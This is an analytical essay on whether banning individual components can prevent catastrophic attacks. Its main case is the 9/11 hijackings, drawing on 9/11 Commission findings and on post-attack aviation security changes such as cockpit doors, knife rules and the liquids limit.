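# Dangerous Capabilities from Harmless Parts: The 9/11 Case and the Limits of Banning Ingredients

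## The argument and its premises

On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners in the United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed after its passengers fought back. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. The hijackers' weapons were mostly small blades, and the destructive force came from ordinary passenger aircraft full of fuel.

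Several writers have drawn a general argument about prevention from that mismatch. It concerns how much a government or a company can achieve by banning or licensing the things an attacker would use. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People can assemble some catastrophic capabilities from components that are common and harmless alone.
2. Those components are too widespread or too useful to ban.
3. The dangerous combinations are too many, or too unforeseen, to list.
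4. People who want to do harm can carry out the assembly.

The conclusion is that rules restricting components one at a time cannot reliably prevent the harm.

A component is any one thing an attack needs: a material, a tool, a skill, a piece of information, access to a place, or a service. Flight training and a seat on the aircraft are therefore components, just as a blade is. A combination is a set of components that together make a serious harm possible when no single one does.

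### Who has argued this way

The numbered form of the argument is a reconstruction from several authors' work. Its central idea is older than the attacks. In *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999), a book on how a weaker country might fight the United States, Qiao and Wang, two senior colonels in the Chinese military, forecast a change in what counts as a weapon. They expected people to wake one morning and find that "quite a few gentle and kind things" had become lethal (quoted in Nealen, *China's Unrestricted Warfare (Pt. 3)*).

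The Toronto scholar Thomas Homer-Dixon made the earliest application to 9/11 the next day, writing in the Globe and Mail of 12 September that the attack showed the downside of spreading technology widely. The essay was republished as *Now Comes the Real Danger* (2001). His fuller version, *The Rise of Complex Terrorism*, appeared in Foreign Policy early in 2002 and named three developments that had made small groups more destructive: better weapons, better communications and computing, and more chances to turn "non-weapon technologies" to destructive ends. On this account, the box cutters were only the "keys" with which the hijackers turned a means of transport into a weapon. In *Complexity, Trust and Terror* (2002), the political theorist Langdon Winner extended the idea to the target. He described the airliner and the skyscraper as two achievements that hold great physical power in check,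 and the attack as a way of releasing the power of both at once.

More recent authors have separated the idea from terrorism. Michael Nielsen (2023), a physicist who writes about how science develops, asks in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple methods of destroying a civilization. He lists four hopes, each close to a denial of one of the premises: that no such method exists, that advanced AI could not find it, that safeguards would keep people from learning it, and that nobody would want to use it or be able to. He has strong doubts about all four.

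Homer-Dixon's comparison of the blades to keys partly undermines the argument it is meant to illustrate. If the blade was only a key, the dangerous component was the aircraft, and Homer-Dixon accordingly denies that the attacks were "low-tech affairs". Whether 9/11 fits premise 1 then depends on what "harmless alone" means. An airliner is harmless in ordinary use, but it is clearly capable of great harm. If "harmless alone" means incapable of great harm, the hijackers combined several minor components with one very dangerous one.

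### Dual use, and two kinds of rule

A kitchen knife is dual-use because it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Information can be dual-use too, but the boundary between its beneficial and harmful uses is harder to see. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) opens with the example of a user asking an AI system which features of viral proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher would need the answer, but no one can tell from the question alone who is asking.

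A component restriction is a rule that bans, licenses or limits one component regardless of what else its holder has. For example, a shop that refuses to sell kitchen knives to children checks the buyer's age, but not what else the buyer owns.

A combination control applies when the same person or group brings several components together. For example, anyone may buy two household cleaners that are safe to use separately, but the labels warn against mixing them. The warning works because nearly everyone who reads it wants to avoid the harm, so it doesn't stop someone who wants to cause it. Drink-driving law is a combination control backed by a penalty. Adults may drive and may drink wine, but they commit an offence if they drive after drinking too much.

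The argument's conclusion applies only to restrictions on components. The four premises do not rule out all controls on combinations, although premise 3 is a problem for any control that depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations.

### How much each premise requires

Premise 1 requires components to be both common and harmless, but a component can be harmless without being common. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that the Hiroshima bomb sounds absurd when described as two inert bodies of material, each light enough for a person to carry. That material was extremely scarce, however, so the bomb is not an example of a weapon made from common parts. Nielsen also points out that a technology's destructive power depends on what surrounds it. Fire, for example, does less damage where builders use fire-resistant materials and a fire service is close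 by. A component that is harmless in one setting can therefore be dangerous in another.

The same thing happens with knowledge. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) uses "scientific dysergy" for cases in which discoveries that are each moderately worrying combine into something much worse. This claim is slightly weaker than premise 1, since the parts are already somewhat worrying, but it may describe more of the real cases.

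Premise 2 combines two reasons that need different evidence. The first is that some things are too widespread for anyone to remove. The second is that a state could remove others, but only through sacrifices nobody would accept. Both reasons apply in the world Bostrom imagines in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where glass, metal and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. Civilization could not give up metal, and although it could stop making glass, fragments of old panes would remain for a long time. Winner's example is real. In 2002 the United States had about 230 million registered cars and trucks, any of which could carry a bomb.

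Whether a component is too useful to ban also depends on the harm one fears. A component can be too useful to ban when the worst likely outcome is a single bombing, but not when it is a pandemic. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which rules that reduce misuse tend to obstruct legitimate use, usually more so when they target the general capability rather than the harmful act. Their longer paper, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), calls restrictions on capabilities "often a blunt tool". Both papers are about AI systems, but the same tradeoff applies to fertiliser and chemistry courses.

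Premise 3 has some support from arithmetic, since 1,000 common items can form more than 41 billion different sets of four, and no agency will inspect them all. But the number supports the premise less than it seems to, because almost all of those sets are harmless and no attacker goes through them at random. Nielsen notes that dangerous weapons generally come from a search guided by understanding. Defenders can use understanding too. A regulator who knows why two chemicals react badly can warn against the whole class without naming every pair of products.

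The argument therefore depends mainly on the second half of the premise, "too unforeseen", and 9/11 is good evidence for it. MIT Technology Review's *The Shock of the Old* (2001) describes how specialists in warfare and terrorism spent the 1990s fearing information warfare and massive chemical or biological attack, and were surprised by something much older. Hijacking was familiar, but *Applying the Isabelle Insider Framework to Airplane Security* (2020) points out that hijackers before 2001 typically had demands that someone could negotiate over. The 9/11 hijackers used known components for an unfamiliar purpose. Qiao and Wang had foreseen the general pattern two years earlier, but that did not give anyone a list to act on.

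Premise 4 contains a claim about motive and a claim about ability. On motive, Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few actors who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. One example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, whose leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it, as Nielsen (2025) recounts in *ASI existential risk*. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, it takes only one of them to cause significant devastation. However, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that terrorist groups with close ties to a local population have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, since they depend on that population for recruits and resources.

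The claim about ability is the more doubtful of the two. According to the same paper, knowledge of how to build a weapon has rarely been the only limiting factor, and material and organisational barriers remain even as AI appears to lower the knowledge barrier. If so, premise 4 is true of some people and some assemblies, but the argument doesn't establish how many, which is an empirical question.

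### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Readers draw two different conclusions from the argument. The weak one is that component restrictions are not enough by themselves, and the strong one is that they are useless, so a government might as well drop them.

The four premises, if true, support the weak conclusion. The strong one needs at least one more premise, that attackers lose nothing when a restriction forces them to substitute another component or method. None of the four implies this. An attacker who has to switch may end up with a weaker weapon, take longer, or attract attention while looking for an alternative, and some will give up. Premise 1 also covers only some catastrophic capabilities. Even if people can build those from common parts, others may depend on a part that is scarce and easy to guard.

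Few writers have imagined a harder case for restriction than Bostrom's nuclear bomb made of glass and metal, yet he does not adopt the strong conclusion. He thinks targeted measures can give partial protection against some dangers. In biology, for example, a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of everybody being free to buy a synthesis machine. Anderljung and Hazell reach a similar position, while accepting that restrictions almost always hinder some good uses. They would rather act later, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit, but they think limits on access are most warranted when some or all of three conditions hold: the potential harm is especially great, other measures work poorly alone, and the restriction can be narrow enough to spare most legitimate users. A supporter of the strong conclusion would have to show that those conditions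 never hold, or that restrictions fail even when they do.

### Three scales of harm

The word "catastrophic" in premise 1 covers events of very different sizes. By Nielsen's account, Aum Shinrikyo's attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. The September 11 attacks killed thousands. Bostrom's "civilizational devastation" is far larger than either. He defines it as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, roughly 400,000 times the number killed on 9/11.

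Evidence from one of these scales may not hold at another, partly because the causes of harm differ. An aircraft releases a fixed amount of energy in one place. A biological agent can copy itself, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) stresses, so a small release may grow into a worldwide disaster. The hijackers killed thousands of people with ordinary components, but this does not show that such components are enough to kill a billion, which might require something much harder to get.

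The value of an imperfect restriction also depends on how much harm a single success would cause. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people each attempt an attack, with an independent 1 per cent chance of success. On average ten succeed, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 per cent. A restriction that halves each person's chance reduces the average to five, but the chance of at least one success stays above 99 per cent. The restriction therefore saves half the victims on average if each success kills dozens, but achieves almost nothing if one success would devastate civilization.

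With only ten people trying, the same restriction lowers the chance of any success from about 9.6 per cent to 4.9 per cent, which would be worthwhile even for harm on the largest scale. The restriction's value therefore depends a good deal on how many people make the attempt. Bostrom accounts for this in his definition of a vulnerable world, in which the more destructive a single incident is, the harder it can be to cause and still endanger civilization.

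The scales also differ in what a society can learn from failure. Nielsen says the usual approach to dangerous technology is mostly to allow innovation and respond to problems as they arise, and he thinks it has worked well for thousands of inventions. This approach depends on society surviving the first bad surprise. Governments could study the hijackings and rewrite aviation rules afterwards, and police could raid Aum's premises. Devastation in Bostrom's sense has no past cases to study, and the first one might leave few institutions able to apply the lesson.

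## What the 9/11 hijackers combined, and which rules applied

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in late 2002 to investigate the attacks, and its aviation staff traced how the hijackers got past each part of airline security. Their fullest account, the Commission's *Staff Report* (2004), describes actual objects and rules against which we can test premise 1. The plot relied on about twelve components, and a different rule applied to almost every one.

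| Component | Ordinary use | Rule on the day | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short knives | Everyday tools | Allowed in the cabin if the blade was under four inches | Screeners had almost nothing to enforce |
| Box cutters | Opening packages | Not allowed in the cabin | Some probably got through |
| Mace or pepper spray | Self-defence | Not allowed without the airline's permission | Callers reported it on two flights |
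| Claims of a bomb | None | A crime if false | No deterrent to people who expected to die |
| Flight training | Becoming a pilot | Instruction and two tests for a licence | All four pilots qualified |
| Tickets | Travel | A no-fly list and a computer check | Flagged ten hijackers, stopped none |
| Visas | Visiting or studying | Necessary for entry | All 19 got in |
| Money | Rent, fees and fares | Banks had to report suspicious transactions | No bank reported any |
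| Nineteen people | Travelling together | No rule against it | Nothing to enforce |
| Cockpit doors | Separating pilots from passengers | Closed and locked in flight | Crews did not always comply, and the doors were weak |
| Crew cooperation | Ending hijackings without deaths | Airlines had to teach it | Crews had the training |
| A fuelled airliner | Carrying passengers | Only qualified crews could fly it | Hijackers took the controls by force |

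### Knives, box cutters and sprays

The evidence points mainly to the hijackers using short knives, though popular accounts usually describe box cutters. The difference matters because airlines allowed short knives in the cabin but not box cutters.

Federal rules required airlines to screen passengers for any "deadly or dangerous weapon". According to the 9/11 Commission's January 2004 staff statement, *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidelines prohibited knives with blades four inches (about 10 centimetres) or longer, knives that were illegal under local law, and tear gas, Mace and similar chemicals. The FAA told airlines to use common sense about anything else.

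The airlines' trade associations wrote down what common sense meant in a Checkpoint Operations Guide, which the FAA approved. Under the edition in force on 11 September:

- Knives with blades under four inches, such as Swiss Army knives and scout knives, could enter the cabin. A screener could still refuse one if a reasonable person would find it "menacing" or if local law banned it.
- Box cutters counted as "restricted" and could not enter the cabin. The screener had to notify a supervisor, and the passenger could put the box cutter in checked baggage instead.
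- Mace and pepper spray counted as hazardous materials, which passengers could not bring without the airline's express permission.

The guide gave screeners no way to tell a box cutter from a pocket utility knife. A checkpoint supervisor at Logan airport in Boston, where two of the four flights began, recalled that in practice screeners allowed a box cutter through only without its blade, but allowed any knife under four inches through intact. Screeners could refuse a menacing knife, but they seem to have seldom used this power. When the 9/11 Commission asked a manager who had overseen screening for one airline whether screeners used that discretion, the manager replied, "It didn't work that way."

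In 1993, the FAA considered banning all knives but rejected the proposal because small blades were hard to detect, and searching for them would have caused many more false alarms and longer queues. Most local laws also let people carry short knives, and the agency did not consider them menacing. Yet a year later, its own threat assessment listed short knives among the system's vulnerabilities. In a 1984 airline training video, an actor playing a hijacker held a short blade to a crew member's throat.

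The 1993 decision supports premise 2 less than it appears to. Regulators chose not to restrict pocketknives, a common object, because searching for them would have been too burdensome. Their usefulness had little to do with it, since hardly anyone needs a pocketknife during a flight. The government banned them from cabins soon after the attacks, so a judgement that a component is too common to restrict may last only until people revise their estimate of the danger.

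Purchase records show that members of three of the four teams bought short-bladed knives or multi-tools in July and August 2001. Mohamed Atta, the group's leader, bought two Swiss Army knives at Zurich airport and a multi-tool in Florida. Investigators found no purchase records for the men on Flight 93, but the FBI recovered 14 knives or pieces of knives, including a box cutter, at the crash site. Some of these may have belonged to other passengers, who were also allowed to carry short knives.

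The 9/11 Commission's *The Four Flights*, another staff statement, compares what passengers and crew reported by phone. Callers mentioned knives on all four flights but box cutters only on Flight 77. They reported a bomb on every flight except Flight 77, and Mace or pepper spray on Flights 11 and 175. An early FAA summary also mentioned a shooting on Flight 11. The *Notes* to the Commission's final report reject that story, partly because the two flight attendants who phoned from the plane described knives and stabbings but no gun, and because witnesses placed a stabbing victim in the supposed shooting victim's seat.

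Nobody has established which weapons passed through which checkpoint, because the checkpoints at Logan and Newark had no cameras. Cameras recorded the Flight 77 team at Dulles airport near Washington. Three of the five men set off a metal detector, and two of them set off a second one. Screeners checked those two with a hand-held detector and let them through. An expert who watched the recording for the 9/11 Commission called the screening "marginal at best", partly because the screeners never found out what had caused the alarms.

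Better screening might have done little to keep the knives off the planes. The 9/11 Commission staff's best guess was that several hijackers carried permitted utility knives, and a screener who found one would have given it back. The sprays are a clearer case of failed enforcement, since they were banned and apparently reached the cabin on at least two flights. Government auditors had been reporting serious weaknesses in checkpoint screening for about 20 years.

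Even so, an effective ban on sprays would probably not have stopped the plot. The hijackers seem to have used spray to drive passengers away from the cockpit, but they also took Flight 77, where neither of the two people who phoned reported spray, a bomb or a stabbing. A few short calls are weak evidence about what happened in the cabin. If the callers' accounts were complete, though, knives and threats were enough to take the plane.

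### Ten flags and no searches

Airlines also ran a check that focused more on passengers than on objects. The Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS) used a formula to score each passenger's possible risk and also selected some passengers at random. Ten of the 19 hijackers were flagged, including Atta, who was apparently chosen at random, and two men at Dulles whom an airline agent found suspicious.

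CAPPS flagged at most 7 per cent of all passengers, so random selection at that rate would have picked one or two of the 19 hijackers. The CAPPS formula seems to have done much better, even without counting Atta and the two men at Dulles.

The flags had little effect. Airlines had to scan a flagged passenger's checked bags for explosives or hold them until the passenger had boarded, but they did not have to search the passenger or the carry-on bags. Four of the ten flagged hijackers had checked no bags, so their flags had no effect. The FAA had designed the procedure to stop someone who would put a bomb on a plane and stay on the ground, so a passenger who boarded no longer fit the threat it was meant to stop.

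A few years earlier, under the manual system that preceded CAPPS, airline staff searched flagged passengers' carry-on bags or checked them for explosives. The 9/11 Commission attributes the later relaxation of these checks to pressures including the price of detection equipment, delays, passengers' complaints and fear of discrimination. Officials also believed that ordinary checkpoint screening was working. The rules also conflicted. The security alert level in force on 11 September called for screeners to search flagged passengers and their carry-on bags, but the directive that set up CAPPS did not require it. The recordings from Dulles and from Portland, Maine, where Atta began his journey, show no sign that anyone did it.

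Such searches might have turned up the sprays or parts of a fake bomb, and would have given screeners a reason to confiscate a menacing knife. They were perhaps the existing system's best chance of stopping the hijackers. But none of the five men on Flight 175 had been flagged, so that team would still have boarded.

### Tickets, visas, money and training

The hijackers obtained most of the other components through ordinary procedures. They bought their tickets in the second half of August with credit cards, debit cards or cash. They chose early transcontinental flights on the Boeing models they had trained for, because those planes would carry a lot of fuel. None of the hijackers was among the 12 people on the FAA's no-fly list, although two were on a State Department watchlist of about 60,000 names.

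The plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000. The hijackers used ordinary American bank accounts, and their transactions did not stand out from those of foreign students or visitors. Money is the component that best fits the description "common and harmless alone", and it is hard to imagine a rule on possessing it that would have identified the hijackers.

All 19 hijackers had entered the United States on visas. Ziad Jarrah, who later flew Flight 93, broke immigration rules by attending flight school full-time as a tourist, but nobody acted on it. In August 2001, an immigration inspector in Florida refused entry to another man, Mohamed al Kahtani, because he found him suspicious, although he had no weapon or forbidden object to go on. The 9/11 Commission (2004) thinks al Kahtani was probably the missing fifth member of the Flight 93 team, which had four hijackers while the other teams had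 five.

Four of the hijackers, one on each flight, held FAA pilot certificates. They had completed their instruction, passed a written exam and a practical test, and practised in simulators. Examiners checked whether candidates could fly safely, as the licensing system required, and had no reason to check why they wanted to learn. One of them, Jarrah, had logged only 100 hours and had no qualification for aircraft with more than one engine, so he could not legally have flown the Boeing 757 he helped to seize. That rule kept unqualified pilots out of airline jobs, but it could not prevent someone from taking the controls by force.

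### A locked door and a policy of cooperation

FAA rules from the 1960s required crews to keep the cockpit door closed and locked during flight. Crews did not always follow these rules, which the FAA enforced inconsistently. A determined person could also force the door open, and crew members needed keys to do their work. Every American Airlines crew member carried one, while United kept one in the cabin. Investigators never discovered how the hijackers entered any of the four cockpits.

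A stronger cockpit door might not have kept the hijackers out, because crews had instructions to cooperate. The FAA developed these instructions, known as the Common Strategy, with the airlines and the FBI in the early 1980s. Crews learned not to overpower hijackers or negotiate with them, and to talk passengers out of heroic gestures. They were to land as soon as possible, communicate with the authorities and play for time, giving way where necessary. In early 2001 the chairman of the pilots' union security committee reportedly responded to a proposal for reinforced cockpit doors by saying that he would open even a vault if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

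There were good reasons for this policy. Hijackers had usually wanted asylum or the release of prisoners, and past cases suggested that the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. One of the FAA officials most involved with the strategy told the 9/11 Commission that suicide "wasn't in the game plan". If the hijackers wanted to live, a crew that fought back would have put everyone aboard at greater risk.

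Cooperation with hijackers is therefore an unusual item in the inventory. Regulators required airlines to teach it because it saved lives; they had not overlooked it or failed to enforce a rule against it. It became useful to the attackers only because they did not intend to land.

### Assembly and redirection

Short knives, tickets, bank accounts and flying lessons fit premise 1 well. Sprays and box cutters are also common items, but airlines had already judged them too dangerous for a passenger cabin, so 9/11 was partly a failure of enforcement. Even with perfect enforcement of every carry-on rule, though, the hijackers could still have brought their short knives aboard.

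The airliners were not harmless parts. Together the four planes carried about 250,000 pounds (114 tonnes) of fuel, and Flight 175 hit the South Tower at more than 580 miles an hour. Aviation authorities licensed pilots, controlled access to aircraft and screened passengers because they knew that airliners could kill many people.

Two ways of carrying out an attack are assembly and redirection. In an assembly, attackers create a new destructive capacity by combining parts that can do little harm individually. In a redirection, they take control of something that already has great destructive capacity and use it against a target. One can tell the two apart by asking where the power to do the damage was the day before the attack.

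The weapon used in the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 did not exist until the attackers assembled it. Timothy McVeigh, with help from Terry Nichols, made a bomb largely from agricultural fertiliser and fuel. He drove it to a federal office building in a rented truck, and the explosion killed 168 people. The two men had also stolen commercial explosives from a quarry, so not all of their materials were everyday goods.

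The attack in Nice in July 2016 was a redirection. A man drove a rented 19-tonne truck into crowds celebrating Bastille Day and killed 86 people. He did not have to build anything, because the truck was already heavy and fast enough to kill. The Oklahoma City attack also involved a rented truck, but there it was used to carry a bomb. Whether an attack is an assembly or a redirection therefore depends on how its components are used.

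The September 11 attacks combined the two methods. The hijackers assembled a means of seizing aircraft from small and mostly ordinary things, and then redirected the aircraft. Homer-Dixon's comparison of the blades to keys is close, but the blades were only one part of what the hijackers needed to seize the aircraft. Airline training material from before the attacks included the case of a man with a knife who broke into a cockpit because he wanted to fly the plane. He killed the pilot and took the controls before the co-pilot subdued him. He had a weapon and access to the cockpit, but no accomplices to hold off the crew. The training material followed this case with a reminder that, under the Common Strategy, crews should not try what the co-pilot had done.

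To stop someone from assembling a weapon, defenders have to watch a large number of ordinary goods, because the parts are available in many places. Someone redirecting a machine has to reach its controls, which defenders can guard if there are few enough machines. The United States had about 25,000 airline flights a day in 2001, and airlines could fit every plane with a stronger cockpit door, as they did after the attacks. Nobody could do the same for the 230 million cars and trucks that Winner counted. The 9/11 case therefore supports the general argument less well than Oklahoma City does, because although the small components were hard to control, the planes that caused nearly all the deaths were large, expensive and already under guard.

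### The expectation that the plane would land

Nineteen men with small knives took control of planes carrying 246 other people. They could do this because almost everyone aboard, and everyone who had written the rules, expected hijackers to land and negotiate. Jane Garvey, who ran the FAA in 2001, later told the 9/11 Commission that the hijackers' most powerful weapon was their knowledge of the policy of cooperating with hijackers.

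The hijackers tried to maintain that expectation. On Flights 11 and 93, a hijacker announced that the plane was returning to the airport, although the Flight 11 message went to air traffic controllers by mistake. Passengers at the back of Flight 11 thought there was a routine medical emergency in first class. People who expect to be safe on the ground in an hour have good reason to stay seated, even if they could overpower the hijackers.

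The hijackers' knowledge of the policy counts as a component because it was information. The expectation itself was in other people's minds, so no screener could have confiscated it. It was also harmless in the full sense of premise 1, and in earlier hijackings it had kept people alive.

The same expectation weakened several defences at once. The FAA layered its security measures so that one would catch what another missed. If two independent layers each miss one attacker in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both, but this calculation fails when both layers rest on the same mistaken assumption. Officials who relied on keeping a passenger's bags off the plane until the passenger boarded assumed that a bomber wanted to live, and those who wrote the Common Strategy assumed the same of a hijacker. An attacker willing to die could get past both, however carefully people applied them.

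In intelligence reports in 1998 and 1999, the FAA considered the possibility that al-Qaeda would crash an airliner into an American landmark, but rated it unlikely and a "last resort". In 2001 the agency mentioned suicide hijacking in a presentation to airlines and airports, but added that there was "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". According to another briefing that spring, a hijacker who wanted to die in a spectacular explosion would probably prefer a domestic flight. Crews received no training for suicide hijackings. The FAA had foreseen this combination in outline and judged it too improbable to prepare for, whereas under Premise 3 such failures come from combinations that nobody could foresee or list.

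Flight 93 shows how quickly the expectation could collapse. The plane left Newark at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late, and two planes had already hit the World Trade Center by the time the hijackers attacked at 9:28. The pilots had received a short text message from United at 9:24 warning them to beware of anyone entering the cockpit, and the captain had asked for confirmation, but four minutes was not enough time for the message to override years of training.

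The passengers had more time. The hijackers moved them to the back of the plane, claimed to have a bomb, and did little to stop them using the phones. From 9:37, one man called his wife several times, and she told him about the World Trade Center. Others heard similar news from their families. The passengers discussed rushing the hijackers, took a vote, and at 9:57 began to fight their way forward. Jarrah rolled the plane from side to side and pitched it up and down to knock them off their feet, but they kept coming. At 10:03 the hijackers crashed the plane into a field in Pennsylvania, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, killing everyone aboard. The 9/11 Commission concludes that the hijackers must have thought the passengers were only seconds from overcoming them.

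The other flights suggest that people needed both the news and time to act on it. On Flight 175, some passengers guessed from the erratic flying that the hijackers were at the controls, and by about nine o'clock they were thinking of storming the cockpit. The plane hit the South Tower three minutes later. On Flight 77, at least one passenger, Barbara Olson, learned of the earlier crashes from her husband, but only about 7 to 18 minutes before the plane hit the Pentagon. There is no report of a revolt. The passengers on Flight 93 attacked about 20 minutes after the first of them heard about the crashes.

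Flight 93 differed from the other flights in more than what its passengers knew. Its team was one man short and waited 46 minutes after take-off to attack, while the other teams attacked within about half an hour. A full team that moved sooner might have reached Washington before the passengers understood what was happening. Still, the hijackers relied on the same kinds of knives, the same sort of cockpit door and the same claim to have a bomb as the men on the earlier planes, and these stopped working once the passengers no longer believed they would land safely.

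## What changed in aviation security after 9/11

The first change came on the morning of the attacks, when the passengers on Flight 93 stopped cooperating with the hijackers. Governments later banned more objects from the cabin and made airlines fit stronger cockpit doors.

These responses address different steps of the attack. A ban on blades removes a tool for taking over the cabin. A strong cockpit door stops hijackers who have taken over the cabin from reaching the controls. Resistance removes the compliance the hijackers relied on.

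### Blades, doors and passengers

The FAA set a 2003 deadline for airlines flying in or to the United States to install cockpit doors that could withstand intruders and small-arms fire. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Mark Stewart and John Mueller (2013) estimate that each door cost $30,000 to $50,000, and that the total came to $300–500 million over ten years, including extra fuel to carry the weight.

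A cockpit door works against a knife, a box cutter or a weapon nobody has thought of. It doesn't depend on a list of forbidden objects, so premise 3 is no obstacle to it. But it does almost nothing against a bomb and doesn't protect the people in the cabin.

The main burdens of banning objects are screeners' time and passengers' lost belongings. The Federal Register's *Prohibited Items; Allowing Small Scissors and Small Tools* (2005) reports that American screeners found about 1.8 million sharp objects in six months of 2005, not counting knives and box cutters, plus 468,000 tools. Nearly all presumably belonged to people who meant no harm. The ban gives some protection against hijackings and ordinary assaults, and the same searches can turn up guns and explosives.

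Resistance by passengers costs almost nothing and works against more kinds of attack than the cockpit door does. Passengers and crew helped to stop a man with a bomb in his shoe in 2001 and another with a bomb in his underwear in 2009. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, called the flying public the best defence. But nobody can schedule or test passenger resistance, and RTCA, an aviation standards body, left passengers out of its analysis of cockpit security because it could not count on them to react in time.

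The instructions for crews, known as the Common Strategy, have also changed from cooperating with hijackers to defending the cockpit, but training has lagged. The government offered a one-day self-defence course at a cost of about $3 million a year, and reportedly fewer than 1 per cent of flight attendants had taken it.

### The list of banned objects

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over airport screening after the attacks, posted lists of banned objects on its website and then published a revised version as a formal rule (TSA, 2003). In March 2005, it added all lighters to the list because Congress had ordered a ban on butane lighters.

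In December 2005 the Transportation Security Administration relaxed its rules to allow pointed scissors with blades of up to four inches and most tools of up to seven inches. Its head, Kip Hawley, complained that screeners were opening many bags "to take away objects that do not pose a great risk" (WUSF, 2005). He wanted them to look for explosives instead.

The TSA accepted that someone could use scissors as a weapon, but argued that stronger cockpit doors, air marshals and armed pilots had made it much harder to seize a plane with them. If small blades are catastrophic only in combination with a weak door, as premise 1 implies, then strengthening the door makes it safer to allow some of them.

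The claim about saving time had weaker support. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in *Aviation Security* (2007) that screeners had spent less than 1 per cent of their time, about a minute a day each, searching for those 1.8 million sharp objects. Thirteen of the 19 airport security directors the GAO asked said that this change and another made around the same time had not freed any staff. Hawley told the auditors he would have allowed the scissors anyway.

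Nine of the 13 aviation organisations and experts GAO consulted supported the change. Some noted that passengers could already carry glass bottles and pens. The four opponents feared more violence in the cabin, and some also thought scissors would make hijacking easier. GAO found no reported incident involving the newly permitted items in the first 14 months, but didn't treat this as proof that they were safe.

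In March 2013 a later head of the TSA, John Pistole, tried to apply the same reasoning to knives. He would have allowed folding knives with blades shorter than 2.36 inches (6 centimetres) and kept the ban on box cutters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA to continue prohibiting carry-on pocket knives on planes*. Pistole told Congress that screeners found about 2,000 small pocketknives a day and spent two or three minutes on each, NDTV reported. That is 67 to 100 hours a day nationwide, very little for an agency that had about 48,000 screeners in 2007.

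Pistole's better argument for allowing small knives was that they could no longer enable terrorists to crash a plane. It did not persuade the flight attendants' unions or the airlines. New Jersey 101.5's *TSA Drops Plan to Allow Small Knives on Planes* reports that 145 members of the House of Representatives signed a letter against the plan. Pistole withdrew it in June, so the TSA continued to allow scissors with four-inch blades while banning even the smallest pocketknife.

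Pistole and the flight attendants were mostly worried about different harms. He was thinking of another 9/11, while they work in the cabin, where the cockpit door does not protect them. If the cockpit door is good, a ban on small knives probably adds little defence against a suicide hijacking. The ban may still be worth having to protect crews from violent passengers, but that is a much smaller harm than the one that led to the ban.

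### The liquids limit

In August 2006, eight months after the TSA relaxed its list to focus on explosives, British authorities broke up a plot to destroy several transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. The plotters did not need to reach the cockpit, so stronger doors would not have stopped them.

The TSA responded by banning all liquids from carry-on bags. According to Fortune (2025), the total ban lasted about six weeks and strained the airlines' baggage systems, because passengers packed their toiletries in checked luggage. The agency then allowed containers of up to 3.4 ounces (100 millilitres) that fit in one small bag. The FBI and other laboratories had found that such small amounts could not blow up an airliner.

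Premise 2 is right that a total ban on liquids was too burdensome to keep, because liquids are so useful. But the limit that replaced it has lasted 20 years in the United States, and the premise does not clearly distinguish between banning liquids and limiting them.

A volume limit is still crude because it treats drinking water like an explosive. Newer scanners use computed tomography (CT) to produce a three-dimensional image of a bag's contents and can detect some threats automatically, according to CBS News. Screeners can therefore look for dangerous liquids and let the others through.

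The change has been slow and uneven. The American limit on liquids was still in force in September 2026. The TSA was considering letting some members of PreCheck, its programme for pre-vetted travellers, carry full water bottles through security at airports whose scanners can tell water from other liquids. According to FOX 29's *TSA may allow full water bottles through airport security for some travelers* (2026), the agency lacks the money to install the technology nationwide.

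Britain has gone further, and many of its airports have dropped the 100-millilitre limit, including Heathrow, which finished a £1 billion upgrade in January 2026. Before that, in June 2024, the government ordered even airports with new scanners to restore the limit, as The Independent recounts. The European Union made a similar reversal that year, which it blamed on a "temporary technical issue", according to *100ml plane limit takes off again* (Beech, 2024).

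Elsewhere, the limit can vary within a single airport. Euro Weekly News' *Goodbye 100ml rule?* (2026) reported in February that some checkpoints at Munich allowed containers of up to two litres while others kept the old 100ml limit. Which?'s *The UK’s airport liquid rules for 2026* warns that a traveller may be able to take a large bottle on the outward flight but not on the return. Better detection can spare ordinary users most of the burden of a restriction, but only where airports can afford the machines and regulators trust them.

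### What each measure is worth

Stewart and Mueller consider one scenario, in which terrorists seize an airliner and crash it into a chosen target. They calculate a security measure's yearly value as

net benefit = *p* × *L* × Δ*R* − *C*

Here *p* is the yearly probability of an attack that would succeed without the measure, *L* is the loss from such an attack, Δ*R* is the reduction in risk, and *C* is the measure's yearly cost. Nobody knows *p*, so they set the net benefit to zero and solve for it, which gives *p* = *C* / (*L* × Δ*R*). Readers can then judge whether attacks are likely to be that frequent.

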